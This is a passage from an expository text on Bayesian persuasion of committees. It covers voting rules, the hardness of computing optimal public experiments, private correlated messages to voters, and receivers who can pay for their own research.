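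His best experiment rules out one of the false states. In state a, it reports "not b" or "not c" with equal probability, and it follows the same rule in the other two states. After "not c", states a and b are equally likely. A and B each expect a payoff of (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 and vote yes, while C knows she will lose and votes no. The other two reports also produce a two-to-one vote, with a different member in the minority, so the proposal always passes.

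Each member is in the majority two times out of three. Her expected payoff is 2/3 × 0.05 − 1/3 × 1 = −0.3, the same as if the committee had adopted the proposal without any evidence. All three would be better off if the politician had run no experiment, because they would then have kept the status quo. Yet nobody votes against her own interest. On each report, the two members who vote yes expect to gain, but they impose a much larger loss on the third.

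The politician cannot win if the vote must be unanimous. The three members' payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so whatever the committee believes, at least one member expects to lose and votes no.

### The two stages of the best experiment

In this example the prior already lies in a gap between winning beliefs, and the politician only has to separate them. More often he must first bring the committee closer to approval. Alonso and Câmara show that he can construct the best experiment as follows:

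1. Fill the gaps in the win set by adding every mixture of the beliefs in it.
2. Treat the enlarged set as the approval beliefs of one imaginary voter, and find the best two-result experiment for her. Alonso and Câmara call this the collective experiment. After its unfavourable result, at least n − k + 1 members, enough to block the proposal, are certain that it would be bad for them.
3. After the favourable result, run a second, targeted experiment. It splits the committee's belief into beliefs that lie in the original win set, so every result wins the votes of some coalition of at least k members.

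The proposal always passes once the collective experiment comes out favourably, so this first stage alone determines how often the politician wins. He can also combine the stages into one experiment with several results.

The members' interests don't have to conflict as sharply as those of A, B and C for targeting to work. Alonso and Câmara, in their *On-Line Appendix*, give an example in which three members, here called D, E and F, would always agree if they knew the state:

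| Proposal | Number per 1,000 | D's payoff | E's payoff | F's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 200 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Middling | 100 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Bad | 700 | −6 | −2 | −3 |

All three voters want to pass only the good proposals, but they differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake. D hardly minds passing a middling proposal but strongly objects to passing a bad one, and E minds middling proposals more than the others do. If one of them decided alone, the politician would use the cutoff rule for a single voter and get 325 approvals per 1,000 proposals from either D or E, and 340 from F.

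Suppose first that one vote is enough. The politician does better by aiming at D and E than at F, even though F is the easiest to persuade. One favourable report covers 50 good proposals and all 100 middling ones, which leaves D exactly indifferent (50 − 50 = 0). Another covers the remaining 150 good proposals and 75 bad ones, which leaves E exactly indifferent (150 − 150 = 0). F would vote no after either report. The two reports get 375 proposals passed, because the politician relies on D to pass the middling proposals and E to pass the bad ones, and each is the member who minds that kind of mistake least.

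The same approach works under simple majority, although the politician now needs F's vote every time. His first favourable report covers 80 good proposals and the 100 middling ones, and D and F vote yes. The second covers 120 good proposals and 40 bad ones, and E and F vote yes. In total, 340 proposals pass. If he merged the two reports, D and E would both vote no and the proposal would fail. Under unanimity he needs both D and E, so he uses a single favourable report that covers all the good and middling proposals and 25 bad ones.

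| Votes needed | Proposals passed per 1,000 | Bad ones among them | D's total payoff | E's total payoff | F's total payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 375 | 75 | −300 | −100 | −105 |
| 2 | 340 | 40 | −90 | −30 | 0 |
| 3 | 325 | 25 | 0 | 0 | +45 |

Under simple majority, the experiment makes D and E worse off, even though all three members want the same proposals to pass. The politician creates the disagreement by leaving the committee unsure which kind of flaw a proposal has. In Alonso and Câmara's terms, his collective experiment moves beliefs in a direction of common interest, since every member regards a favourable result as good news, while his targeted experiment moves them in a direction of opposing interest, where good news for D is bad news for E.

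When the members rank the states in the same order, the politician does at least as well under a k-voting rule as he would if the kth easiest member to persuade decided alone. Without a common ranking, disagreement can hurt him. Another example in the appendix has six members in two factions of three. All six would reject the proposal in the same two states, but the factions disagree about which of those states is worse. Evidence tailored to the strictest member of one faction persuades nobody in the other, so once a proposal needs four or more votes, the politician does no better than under unanimity.

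A committee can also require an experiment with more possible results than a single decision-maker, for whom two are always enough. Alonso and Câmara show that the politician never needs more results than the smaller of two numbers, the number of states and one plus the number of possible coalitions of exactly k members. If there are only two states and everyone agrees on which is better, there are no gaps to exploit, so two results are again enough.

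The politician may not need an experiment of his own. He can privately show the state to an endorser whose policy preferences are public knowledge and let her make a cheap-talk statement to the members. Alonso and Câmara show that if he can choose any endorser, he wins as often as with the best experiment. The ideal endorser is less biased towards the proposal than he is, but more biased than the members. A plain statement of support is generally not enough, because she has to indicate which coalition should vote for the proposal.

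### A committee with three thresholds

With two states, the effect of the voting rule is easy to calculate. Suppose a proposal is good with probability 0.3, and three members have indifference thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. The first member is as demanding as the judge in the courtroom example. A favourable result that raises the committee's belief to 0.5 wins only the first member's vote. Raising it to 0.6 also wins the second member's vote, and raising it to 0.75 wins all three.

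To get k votes, the politician therefore has to persuade the member with the kth lowest threshold. The formula for a single receiver gives approval probabilities of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. To compare the members' payoffs, let a member with threshold t gain 1 − t from a good proposal and lose t from a bad one, which makes her indifferent at a belief of t. For 100 proposals, the totals are:

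| Votes needed | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Payoff at threshold 0.5 | Payoff at threshold 0.6 | Payoff at threshold 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −6 | −15 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | +5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | +10 | +6 | 0 |

All the good proposals pass under every voting rule. A stricter rule would block some of them if the evidence stayed the same, but the politician responds to it by running a more informative experiment. As with a single judge, he reduces only the number of bad proposals that pass. A bad proposal has a 3/7 chance of passing when one vote is enough, 2/7 under simple majority and 1/7 under unanimity.

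The member whom the politician only just persuades is no better off with the experiment, for the same reason as the lone judge. Members with lower thresholds gain because this member demands stronger evidence than they would have required, while those with higher thresholds lose because the proposal passes on evidence they consider too weak.

### Who gains, and which rule members prefer

In the last table, no member gains when one vote is enough, one gains under simple majority, and two gain under unanimity. Alonso and Câmara prove that under every non-unanimous rule, at most k − 1 members are strictly better off than with no experiment, so at least n − k + 1 are equally well off or worse off. Under simple majority with an odd number of members, this latter group is a majority.

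Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose k members gained, and all the favourable results were merged into one. At the merged belief, those k members would strictly prefer to approve, so this one result would pass the proposal. Because their preference is strict, the politician could then mix in some of the proposals that the committee currently rejects and still keep all k votes. His original experiment was therefore not the best one.

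At least n − k + 1 members are strictly worse off if the politician can reach his best approval rate only by targeting different coalitions, as he did with D and E. Under unanimity, the experiment leaves nobody worse off, because the proposal passes only when every member finds the evidence good enough.

If a committee has an odd number of members (at least three) and would reject the proposal on the prior, a majority of its members weakly prefer unanimity to simple majority, meaning that they like it at least as much. This is because most members do no better than the status quo under simple majority, and nobody does worse than the status quo under unanimity. The argument holds even if the members have nothing in common. But if most members would pass the proposal on the prior, unanimity might make them worse off. In the extreme case, one member who dislikes the proposal in every state would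 always block it.

The preference extends to less drastic rules if the members rank the states in the same order. Each member then has a favourite k, and moving the rule further from it in either direction never raises her payoff. Under the same two conditions as before, a majority also weakly prefer every supermajority rule to simple majority, and strictly prefer any that makes approval less likely but still possible.

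Even with a common ranking, members may have different favourites. Suppose the voter from the earlier three-state example sits on a committee with an enthusiast and a hardliner. All three gain 1 from a good proposal. The original voter loses 1 from a middling proposal and 2 from a bad one. The enthusiast gains 0.5 from a middling proposal and loses 1 from a bad one, while the hardliner loses 6 from a middling proposal and 8 from a bad one. The prior probabilities are still 0.3 for good, 0.2 for middling and 0.5 for bad.

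Under simple majority the politician runs the same experiment as before, so every good and middling proposal passes, along with a tenth of the bad ones. Under unanimity the politician has to satisfy the hardliner, so only a quarter of the middling proposals pass and none of the bad ones do. The enthusiast's expected payoff is 0.35 under simple majority and 0.325 under unanimity. She prefers simple majority because unanimity blocks middling proposals that she likes. The other two prefer unanimity.

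All the members prefer unanimity if they rank the states in the same order and would make the same decision in every state if they knew it. D, E and F meet both conditions, and so do the three members with different thresholds. The politician never gives up a proposal that such a committee would want to pass, so a stricter rule can only block proposals that nobody wants. If the members rank the states differently, they may not all prefer unanimity, even if they would agree on every decision when they knew the state.

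Alonso and Câmara show that the results for members who rank the states in the same order still hold if the politician privately learns the state before he chooses the experiment. The results also hold if he cares about the state, as long as he shares the members' ranking.

A committee usually can't choose a new voting rule for each proposal, but it can set one for a recurring type of decision when it knows which way outsiders are likely to be biased. Alonso and Câmara give the example of a jury. If prosecutors are generally keener to convict than jurors are, requiring more votes for a conviction should lead prosecutors to produce better evidence.

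### Why members cannot simply insist on full disclosure

Members still get much less under unanimity than they would under full disclosure. In the committee with three thresholds, full disclosure would pass the 30 good proposals and no bad ones, giving members payoffs of 15, 12 and 7.5, compared with 10, 6 and 0 under unanimity. Like the single judge, they would gain from promising to reject anything short of full disclosure, but would find that promise just as hard to keep.

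Suppose the members make this promise under simple majority, and a favourable result then leaves them 70 percent sure that the proposal is good. The members with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 now want to approve it, and their two votes are enough. Only the third member wants to keep the promise. The politician knows this, so he can go back to the experiment he would have chosen under simple majority without the promise.

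A written contract wouldn't help the third member much, because she would have to prove in court that the experiment had not been informative enough. Alonso and Câmara point out that a voting rule is much easier to enforce, since anyone can count the votes. Under a unanimity rule, a member who finds the evidence too weak can block the proposal herself.

### How hard the best experiment is to find

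Examples like these can be solved by hand. In principle, a larger committee needs only a larger linear program, with one variable for each pair of a state and a winning coalition, but the number of coalitions grows very fast. Nine members can form 126 coalitions of five, and 101 members can form more than 10²⁹ coalitions of 51.

Computer scientists have looked for methods that avoid listing the coalitions, but most of their findings are negative. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) study many receivers who each make a yes-or-no choice after seeing the same public result. They prove that getting within any constant factor of the sender's best payoff is NP-hard, even if his payoff is the sum of an amount for each receiver who says yes. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's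 size) would also yield polynomial-time methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most researchers believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The result is stronger for k-voting rules. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud*, prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the politician any given fraction of his best chance of winning, however small. Such a method would have to determine whether any evidence could win over a given committee. They also find that the difficulty disappears if he can send each member a separate private message.

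Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020) prove in *Public Bayesian Persuasion* that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, finding a good experiment takes more than polynomial time even when members are willing to vote yes at a small expected loss, ε. Allowing small errors of this kind did make the problem easier for the broker advising an investor.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables meets every condition. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method of solving the puzzle needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

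Castiglioni and colleagues convert such a puzzle into a committee by encoding it in linear inequalities, one for each member. Each member's vote depends on whether the common belief satisfies their inequality. If the puzzle has a solution, some experiment gets the proposal passed every time, but if it has none, no belief leads k members to vote for it, even when members tolerate a loss of ε. Any method that finds a reasonably good experiment for this committee therefore solves the puzzle.

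The conversion turns a puzzle of size n into a much larger committee problem, of size N = 2^√n up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since the logarithm of N is about √n, 2^n steps for the puzzle correspond to roughly N^(log N) steps for the committee problem. Such running times are called quasi-polynomial, and they grow faster than any fixed power of N but much more slowly than an exponential in N.

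Castiglioni and colleagues also give a method that runs in quasi-polynomial time whether or not the hypothesis holds. If one draws states at random from a belief and uses their average as a new belief, about log N/ε² draws are enough to keep every member's expected payoff within ε of its original value. The politician therefore needs to consider only beliefs that are averages of that many states. There are quasi-polynomially many of these, and a linear program finds the best way to combine them.

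In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

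Both NP-hardness results still hold, because they rely only on P ≠ NP and the new algorithms are far from polynomial. The quasi-polynomial method also still works. The claim that nothing much faster is possible for approximate experiments is now unproven, but it may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

There is still good reason to doubt that anyone will find a polynomial-time method for the approximate problem. The conversion from puzzles to committees remains valid, so such a method would solve 3-SAT in about 2^√n steps, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This would be a far bigger advance than the one in October. The quasi-polynomial lower bound would follow from a weaker hypothesis, that the exponent for 3-SAT cannot be smaller than n divided by some fixed power of log n, because the bound already ignores factors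 of that size. OpenAI's algorithm is compatible with this weaker hypothesis, but there is less reason to be confident in it now that the original hypothesis has failed.

The refutation of ETH makes no practical difference to someone designing an experiment. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

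Some versions of the committee problem are easier. Castiglioni and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method by Cheng and co-authors that allows small losses for the members and may fall short of the best achievable number of votes by a small fraction of the membership. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) extends this approach to elections in which candidates compete district by district. If the number of states is fixed, a method from Xu's *On the Tractability of Public Persuasion with No Externalities* (2019) finds the exact optimum in polynomial time under a mild technical condition. If the committee is small, the politician can list the winning coalitions and solve the linear program directly. The problem remains hard when there are both many members and many states.

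## Choosing between a public experiment and separate messages to members

A lobbyist can publish one study for the whole committee to read, or brief the members one at a time and give them different results. Either way, he commits to a publicly known design, but in private briefings each member sees only her own message.

The concave closure no longer solves the sender's problem when he sends members private messages. Under a public experiment all members hold the same belief, so one can plot the sender's payoff against that belief. Private messages can give each member a different belief, and even knowing all of these beliefs isn't enough to predict the votes. A vote matters only when it decides the outcome, so a careful member considers how likely the proposal is to be good in those cases. That probability depends on which messages the others may have received and how they respond to them.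 Two members who both think a proposal is 30 percent likely to be good may therefore vote differently.

Bayes plausibility also constrains the sender much less when messages are separate. A member's belief must still average out to the prior over all cases, but her vote depends only on her belief in cases where that vote is pivotal. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, point out that if pivotal cases are rare, this belief can be almost anything, because the many other cases bring the average back to the prior.

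A linear program still works. The sender needs only two messages, "yes" and "no", and for each state ω he chooses the probability of every combination of them. Under a k-voting rule, member i is willing to follow a "yes" if

Σ μ₀(ω) δᵢ(ω) × Pr(i and exactly k − 1 others get "yes" | ω) ≥ 0,

where δᵢ(ω) is her net payoff from approval in state ω. The same sum must be zero or less for the cases in which she gets "no" and exactly k − 1 others get "yes".

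### Three members and a majority vote

Suppose three members each have a threshold of 0.5, the prior is 0.3, and two votes are enough. A public experiment gets approval with probability 0.6, as it did with the single judge.

Suppose the sender uses private messages and each member votes based only on her own message. He sends "yes" to everyone when the proposal is good. For 45 of the 70 bad proposals, he sends "yes" to two members chosen at random and "no" to the third, and for the other 25 he sends "no" to everyone. Each member gets "yes" for 30 good proposals and for two thirds of the 45 bad ones, which is also 30. After a "yes", she believes the proposal is good with probability exactly 0.5, so she votes for it, and 75 proposals pass. The sender gains because each member will tolerate 30 false "yes" messages, which lets him send 90 in total, and he needs only two of them to pass a bad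 proposal instead of the three a public experiment requires.

This plan fails if members think about when their votes count. When the proposal is good, all three get "yes" and no single vote matters. When exactly two get "yes", each of those two votes decides the outcome, and the proposal is certainly bad. A member who expects the others to follow their messages should therefore vote no even after getting "yes". *Persuading Strategic Voters* shows more generally that, under the private scheme that is best for the outsider when members vote on their own message alone, voting that way isn't in any member's interest.

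The sender can avoid the problem by ensuring that no vote is ever pivotal. With three members, he must send everyone the same message, which brings the probability of approval back to 0.6. With five members and three votes needed, he can send "yes" to four members chosen at random for some of the bad proposals and get approval with probability 0.675.

He can do much better by making some votes pivotal when the proposal is good:

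| Messages | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "yes" to all three | 27 | 66 | passes |
| "yes" to two random members, "no" to the third | 3 | 0 | passes |
| "no" to all three | 0 | 4 | fails |

Now 96 of 100 proposals pass. If a member gets "yes" and expects the others to follow their messages, she strictly prefers to vote for the proposal. If all three got "yes", it passes whatever she does. Her vote decides the outcome only if exactly one of the others also got "yes", and this happens only when the proposal is good. She would have the same preference at any threshold below 1, so the same messages would work on the committee with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75.

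A member who gets "no" is never pivotal, because the other two either both vote for the proposal or both vote against it. She gets "no" for one good proposal and four bad ones, so she believes the proposal is good with probability 0.2, and she may as well vote on that belief. The sender can also give her a strict reason to vote no by sending "yes" to one random member, instead of to nobody, for the four bad proposals in the last row. A member who gets "no" is then pivotal only when the proposal is bad, and the incentives after "yes" don't change.

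The sender has arranged for each member to be pivotal for two proposals in 100, both of them good. Of the other 98, 28 are good, or about 29 percent, so her belief that a proposal is good still averages 0.3. The sender can bring the probability of approval as close to 1 as he likes by making the second and third rows of the table rarer in the same proportion.

Separate messages leave the members worse off. If each member gains 0.5 from a good proposal and loses 0.5 from a bad one, each has a net loss of 18 over the 100 proposals, whereas each breaks even under the public experiment.

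*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) proves that near-certain approval is possible under every rule short of unanimity, even if the members would disagree when fully informed. For example, a sender who needs only one vote from two members almost always sends "yes" to both. Occasionally he sends "yes" to only one, far more often when the proposal is good for both than in any other state, which makes a "yes" believable. When the proposal is bad for both, he occasionally sends "no" to both, so that a "no" is believable too.

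Each extra vote required leads to somewhat better evidence when the experiment is public, but with private messages only the move to unanimity makes a difference. On the committee with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, a sender using private messages gets approval with probability close to 1 if he needs two votes and 0.4 if he needs all three.

### How easily the scheme breaks

The three-member scheme depends on every member reasoning as if her vote were pivotal. After "yes", a member's belief based on her message alone is 29/95, or about 0.31, so a member who ignores whether her vote is pivotal votes no. If one member does this, the proposal needs both of the other votes, so each of those two members is pivotal whenever the other gets "yes". In those cases 28 proposals are good and 66 are bad, so the other two also vote no and nothing passes.

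Small mistakes have a similar effect. If members sometimes vote against their messages by accident, a "yes" vote can be pivotal even when all three members got a "yes" message, and most proposals that get three "yes" messages are bad. The scheme fails once the error rate exceeds about one vote in 40. A version that passes 99.6 percent of proposals fails above about one in 400.

Members could also defeat the scheme by comparing messages before voting. They would see that a proposal with three "yes" messages is only 29 percent likely to be good, and they would pass only the three proposals in the middle row. Bardhi and Guo note that members who would agree after pooling their information can share it truthfully in equilibrium. In another equilibrium, members ignore one another's reports, but those with identical interests have little reason to settle on it.

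Even if the members don't talk to each other, all three might vote no regardless of their messages, because no single vote would change the outcome and each member's own belief would favour rejection. They might also all vote yes regardless. *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023) finds that the second outcome is the sender's best equilibrium and calls it unappealing. The scheme in the table is more convincing because a member who gets "yes" has a positive reason to follow it, but that reason rests on two cases in 100.

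Private messages also work less well if members bear a small personal cost for supporting the proposal. Each member votes yes 95 times, and her vote is needed to pass a good proposal in two of those cases, for a total gain of 1. If each yes vote costs her more than about 0.01, for instance in angry letters from constituents, she stops following the messages. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) centres its model on such costs. It finds that private messages still give the sender a higher chance of approval than public ones, because he can treat members differently. Members with low costs are more likely than those with high costs to vote for the proposal when it is the wrong choice. The 2018 working paper by Chan and colleagues adds that approval can't be certain if every member, deciding alone, would reject the proposal on the prior.

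*Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) describes the best messages to send when some members are harder to convince than others. These messages create several winning coalitions. A member belongs to more than one of them and can't tell from her message which one has formed.

### Large electorates

To create a coalition with exactly enough votes, the sender must know how many votes he needs and how each member will respond. Heese and Lauermann study elections in which he knows much less. Voters' thresholds are private, each side has partisans who vote for it whatever the evidence, and every voter has her own noisy information about the state.

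Without a sender, a large electorate of this kind almost always passes good proposals and rejects bad ones. This is a version of the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote can combine scattered information into the right decision. A public message doesn't change the outcome, because the voters' own information still decides the election whatever common belief the message creates. Messages drawn independently for each voter don't change it either, since they only add to the scattered information. Heese and Lauermann prove that messages that are both private and correlated can produce any outcome, including approval of every proposal or of only the bad ones.

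To get every proposal approved, the sender uses three messages, here called a, b and z:

- If the proposal is good, everyone usually gets a. Occasionally almost everyone gets z and a few voters get b.
- If the proposal is bad, everyone usually gets b. Occasionally everyone gets z.

A voter who gets a knows that the proposal is good. Judging by the message alone, a voter who gets b should be almost certain that it is bad. But suppose she expects other voters with b to support it. If everyone has b, the proposal wins by a wide margin and her vote doesn't affect the result. A tie is much more likely if almost everyone else got z and had to rely on their own information, which splits the vote more evenly. In that case, the sender sends b only when the proposal is good. She therefore votes yes, and so does every other voter with b except the partisans opposed to the proposal, which is what she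 expected.

The same messages work for any prior, mix of thresholds and private information that the model allows, because the voters adjust their behaviour. The sender also needs very little commitment. The scheme almost always sends his preferred message already, so he can be free to send whatever he likes most of the time.

The method can work with few voters. Heese and Lauermann give an example in which 11 voters choose the sender's policy with probability 93 percent. In the 2021 version of their paper, with a prior of 1/3 and 15 voters, the probability is above 80 percent. The method can also work when some voters don't think about ties. With 199 voters, of whom 40 percent vote on their information alone, the sender still succeeds almost every time, whereas the three-member scheme fails if even one member votes this way.

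The same messages also allow another equilibrium, in which good proposals pass and bad ones fail. Heese and Lauermann argue that the manipulated equilibrium is easier to reach. A voter who receives message b only has to interpret it as if almost everyone else received z, whereas in the other equilibrium she has to work out how the whole electorate's preferences affect the chance of a tie. This argument is partly convincing, but voters still have to base their votes on the possibility of a tie, which almost never occurs in a large election, and a voter who ignores that possibility loses almost nothing.

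### Why Wang finds that private messages hurt the sender

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, Wang (2015) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the sender never does better with private messages than with a public one and may do worse. The sender has much less freedom in Wang's model. He designs a single test, and each member privately sees the result of a separate run. The results are independent given the state, so the sender can't arrange for exactly two members to get "yes".

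For the three members with thresholds of 0.5, Wang's formula gives a best test in which a good proposal always produces "yes" and a bad one does so with probability √(3/7), or about 0.65. Two members follow their results and the third always votes no. A bad proposal passes only if both runs wrongly produce "yes", which happens with probability 3/7, so the total probability of approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, the same as with a public experiment.

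None of the three members would gain by voting differently. A member who follows her result is pivotal if the other follower votes yes. When both get "yes", the proposal is good in 30 cases and bad in 30, so she is indifferent. The third member is pivotal only when the other two results differ, and then the proposal is certainly bad, so she does best to vote no.

But the sender can't count on this outcome, because the same test also has an equilibrium in which everybody votes no and he gets nothing. A public experiment has no such equilibrium in Wang's model, where, by assumption, each member votes according to her own belief even when her vote can't change the result.

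The papers therefore disagree mainly because they allow different links between the members' messages:

| Work | How members' messages are related | Result for the sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alonso and Câmara | Everyone sees the same result | 0.6 in the three-member example |
| Wang | Separate runs of one test | At most 0.6 in the same example |
| Bardhi and Guo, evidence on all members' concerns | Any correlation | Near-certain approval unless the rule is unanimity |
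| Bardhi and Guo, evidence only on each member's own concern | Separate tests, each drawn independently | Approval never certain |
| Chan and colleagues, *Pivotal persuasion* | May be correlated | Better than a public experiment when yes votes are costly |
| Heese and Lauermann | Any correlation, but unrelated to voters' own information | Any outcome in some equilibrium of a large election |

Bardhi and Guo show that if every combination of members who benefit and members who lose is possible, the sender can get near-certain approval even when he draws each member's message independently. Each draw must depend on the whole list of who benefits. When exactly k members would benefit, he usually sends "yes" to those k and "no" to the rest, so a member who gets "yes" and is pivotal can be confident that she would benefit. This doesn't work in the running example, where a proposal is either good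 for everyone or bad for everyone.

Bardhi and Guo prove that under any voting rule short of unanimity, every member is better off if the evidence she receives concerns only her own area. A committee that can't stop private briefings could therefore limit each briefing to that member's area.

### Unanimity: who gains and who learns most

Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes yes. Each member can therefore assume that the others have been told to vote yes, so keeping the messages private gives the sender no advantage. Bardhi and Guo show that the sender's best scheme still works if he reads all the messages aloud, or if the members vote one after another in any order.

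The model fits a project that needs approval from several regulators, such as one for safety and one for consumer protection. Each member gains 1 if the project is sound in her area and loses a known amount if it isn't. The prior probability that the project is sound is the same in every area, but the losses differ, so some members are more demanding than others.

When every message can depend on all the areas, the sender leaves the most demanding members indifferent, and only the more lenient ones can gain. If the areas are always sound or unsound together, he leaves only the strictest member indifferent, as on the committee with three thresholds. If the areas are less closely related, he may have to leave several members indifferent.

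In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, each of three areas is sound with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The strictest member loses 20 from an unsound project, the middle member loses 15, and the most lenient member loses about 10. The sender always gets approval if the project is sound everywhere or unsound only in the most lenient member's area. Of the schemes that are best for him, the one that benefits her most also gets approval for about 70 percent of projects that are unsound only in the middle member's area, and for 54 percent of those unsound only in the strictest member's area. About 91 percent of all projects pass. The two stricter members gain nothing and the lenient member gains a little, but other schemes that are equally good for the sender leave her with no gain either.

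If each regulator may see evidence only on her own area, the approval rate in this example falls to about 90 percent. The areas are independent, so one regulator's approval gives no information about another's area. The sender therefore has to persuade each regulator as if she were the only one, which leaves all three indifferent.

When the areas are related, each member also learns from the fact that the others approve. The sender can then give members evidence of very different quality. Bardhi and Guo show that the best scheme divides them into at most three groups:

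- The strictest members learn whether the project is sound in their area.
- The middle group gets partial information. A member of this group always gets "yes" if her area is sound, and sometimes if it isn't.
- The most lenient members always get "yes", so they rubber-stamp whatever the others decide.

Some groups may have no members. In one example with three members, all the areas are sound with probability 0.24, all are unsound with probability 0.72, and the rest of the time they are mixed. If the members' losses are 41, 40 and 39, the strictest member never gets "yes" when her own area is unsound, while the other two get it 61 and 64 percent of the time when theirs are. If the losses are 31, 30 and 24, the strictest member gets "yes" 0.3 percent of the time when her area is unsound, and the other two get it 52 and 100 percent of the time.

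A biased sender can benefit from giving his toughest critic more information than he needs to win her vote. This loses him some approvals, but her approval becomes strong evidence that the project is sound in other areas too, so he can be much less careful with the other members. The strategy helps him only if there are at least three members, because the benefit grows with the number of people her vote reassures. The areas must also be moderately related. If they are nearly independent, her vote reassures nobody, and if they nearly always agree, the others will follow her even when her own information is imperfect.

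The strictest and the most lenient members can gain from such a scheme. Those in the middle gain nothing, except possibly the strictest of the partly informed members. The strictest member of all never does worse than she would if the evidence covered every area, because the sender would then always leave her indifferent.

The scheme also requires members to know how good each other's tests are. If each member sees only her own test, the sender is tempted to loosen the strictest member's test very slightly, since that member would still follow a "yes". Bardhi and Guo show that this temptation rules out full information for her, but not the nearly full information in the second example.

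### Briefing the members whose support convinces the rest

Caillaud and Tirole had already studied this kind of influence in *Consensus building* (2007). As Bardhi and Guo describe that model, a project's sponsor can give a member access to the full evidence on her own payoff or withhold it, but he can't fine-tune a test. A member with access must spend time or money to examine the evidence, so the sponsor has to choose whom to brief.

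Suppose examining the evidence lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, approving a good project raises it by 0.5, and approving a bad one lowers it by 0.5. If she believes the probability that the project is good is below 0.4, she rejects it without looking, because it is too unlikely to be good to justify the examination. If she believes the probability is above 0.6, she approves without looking. She examines the evidence only if her belief is between 0.4 and 0.6.

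Suppose a project needs the approval of both members of a committee. The pessimist thinks the project is good for her with probability 0.3, and the moderate thinks it is good for her with probability 0.45. The probability that it is good for both is 0.28. On her own, the pessimist would reject the project without examining the evidence. The sponsor therefore briefs only the moderate, who examines the evidence and approves if the project is good for her. Given that approval, the probability that the project is also good for the pessimist is 0.28/0.45, or about 0.62, so she approves without examining the evidence herself. The project passes 45 percent of the time.

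He does better with these two members than with the pessimist alone, even though he needs an extra vote. In Bardhi and Guo's model, where members get information without effort, needing another member's consent can never help him. Caillaud and Tirole find that it sometimes can, because a member who is willing to study the information may persuade one who isn't.

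## Designing for a receiver who can investigate

The sponsor in Caillaud and Tirole's model decides who gets to see the evidence. Many receivers don't depend on the sender in this way. A politician who gets a free study from a tobacco company can order one of her own, and a judge may be able to appoint her own expert. Matysková and Montes (2023), in *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition*, add this possibility to the standard model. The game now has three stages:

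1. The sender publicly chooses a free experiment. Its result moves the receiver from her prior to an interim belief.
2. She can do research of her own, at her own expense. What she finds moves her from the interim belief to a posterior.
3. She makes her decision.

The sender cares about her research only because it may change what she decides.

### What research costs and when she stops

The receiver can investigate as flexibly as the sender. She can choose any spread of posteriors whose average is her interim belief, but she pays more for research that she expects to teach her more. Matysková and Montes mostly use the Shannon cost, which measures uncertainty by entropy. For a belief p between two states, entropy is

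H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is zero when she is certain and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when p is 0.5. If μ is her interim belief and γ her posterior, her research costs

λ × (H(μ) − the expected value of H(γ)).

λ is the amount the judge gives up for each unit of research, measured here in correct verdicts. If λ is 1, a judge who starts at 0.5 would have to give up 0.69 to become certain. Certainty would raise her chance of a correct verdict by only 0.5, so she won't seek it. She may still choose a less conclusive investigation.

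Her problem has the same form as the sender's, so the concave closure solves it too. At a posterior γ of at least 0.5 the judge convicts and is right with probability γ, and below 0.5 she acquits and is right with probability 1 − γ. Adding λH(γ) to this payoff gives a curve with two humps and a dip at 0.5. The closure bridges the dip with a horizontal line between the tops of the humps, and these are the two beliefs at which her research ends. On the right-hand hump the curve is γ + λH(γ), whose slope is 1 − λ ln(γ/(1 − γ)). The slope is zero when γ/(1 − γ) = e^(1/λ), which gives the upper persuasion threshold:

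γ = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)).

By symmetry, the lower threshold is 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). If λ is 1, the thresholds are about 0.73 and 0.27. A judge whose interim belief is 0.73 or higher convicts at once, and one whose belief is 0.27 or lower acquits at once. In between, she investigates and always ends with a belief of 0.27 or 0.73. Her interim belief then affects only how likely each outcome is.

The upper threshold is above 0.5 at any finite price, because a judge who is exactly undecided always does a little research. Even weak evidence settles that judge's verdict, and a small reduction in uncertainty costs very little.

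### Why the sender leaves her nothing to look for

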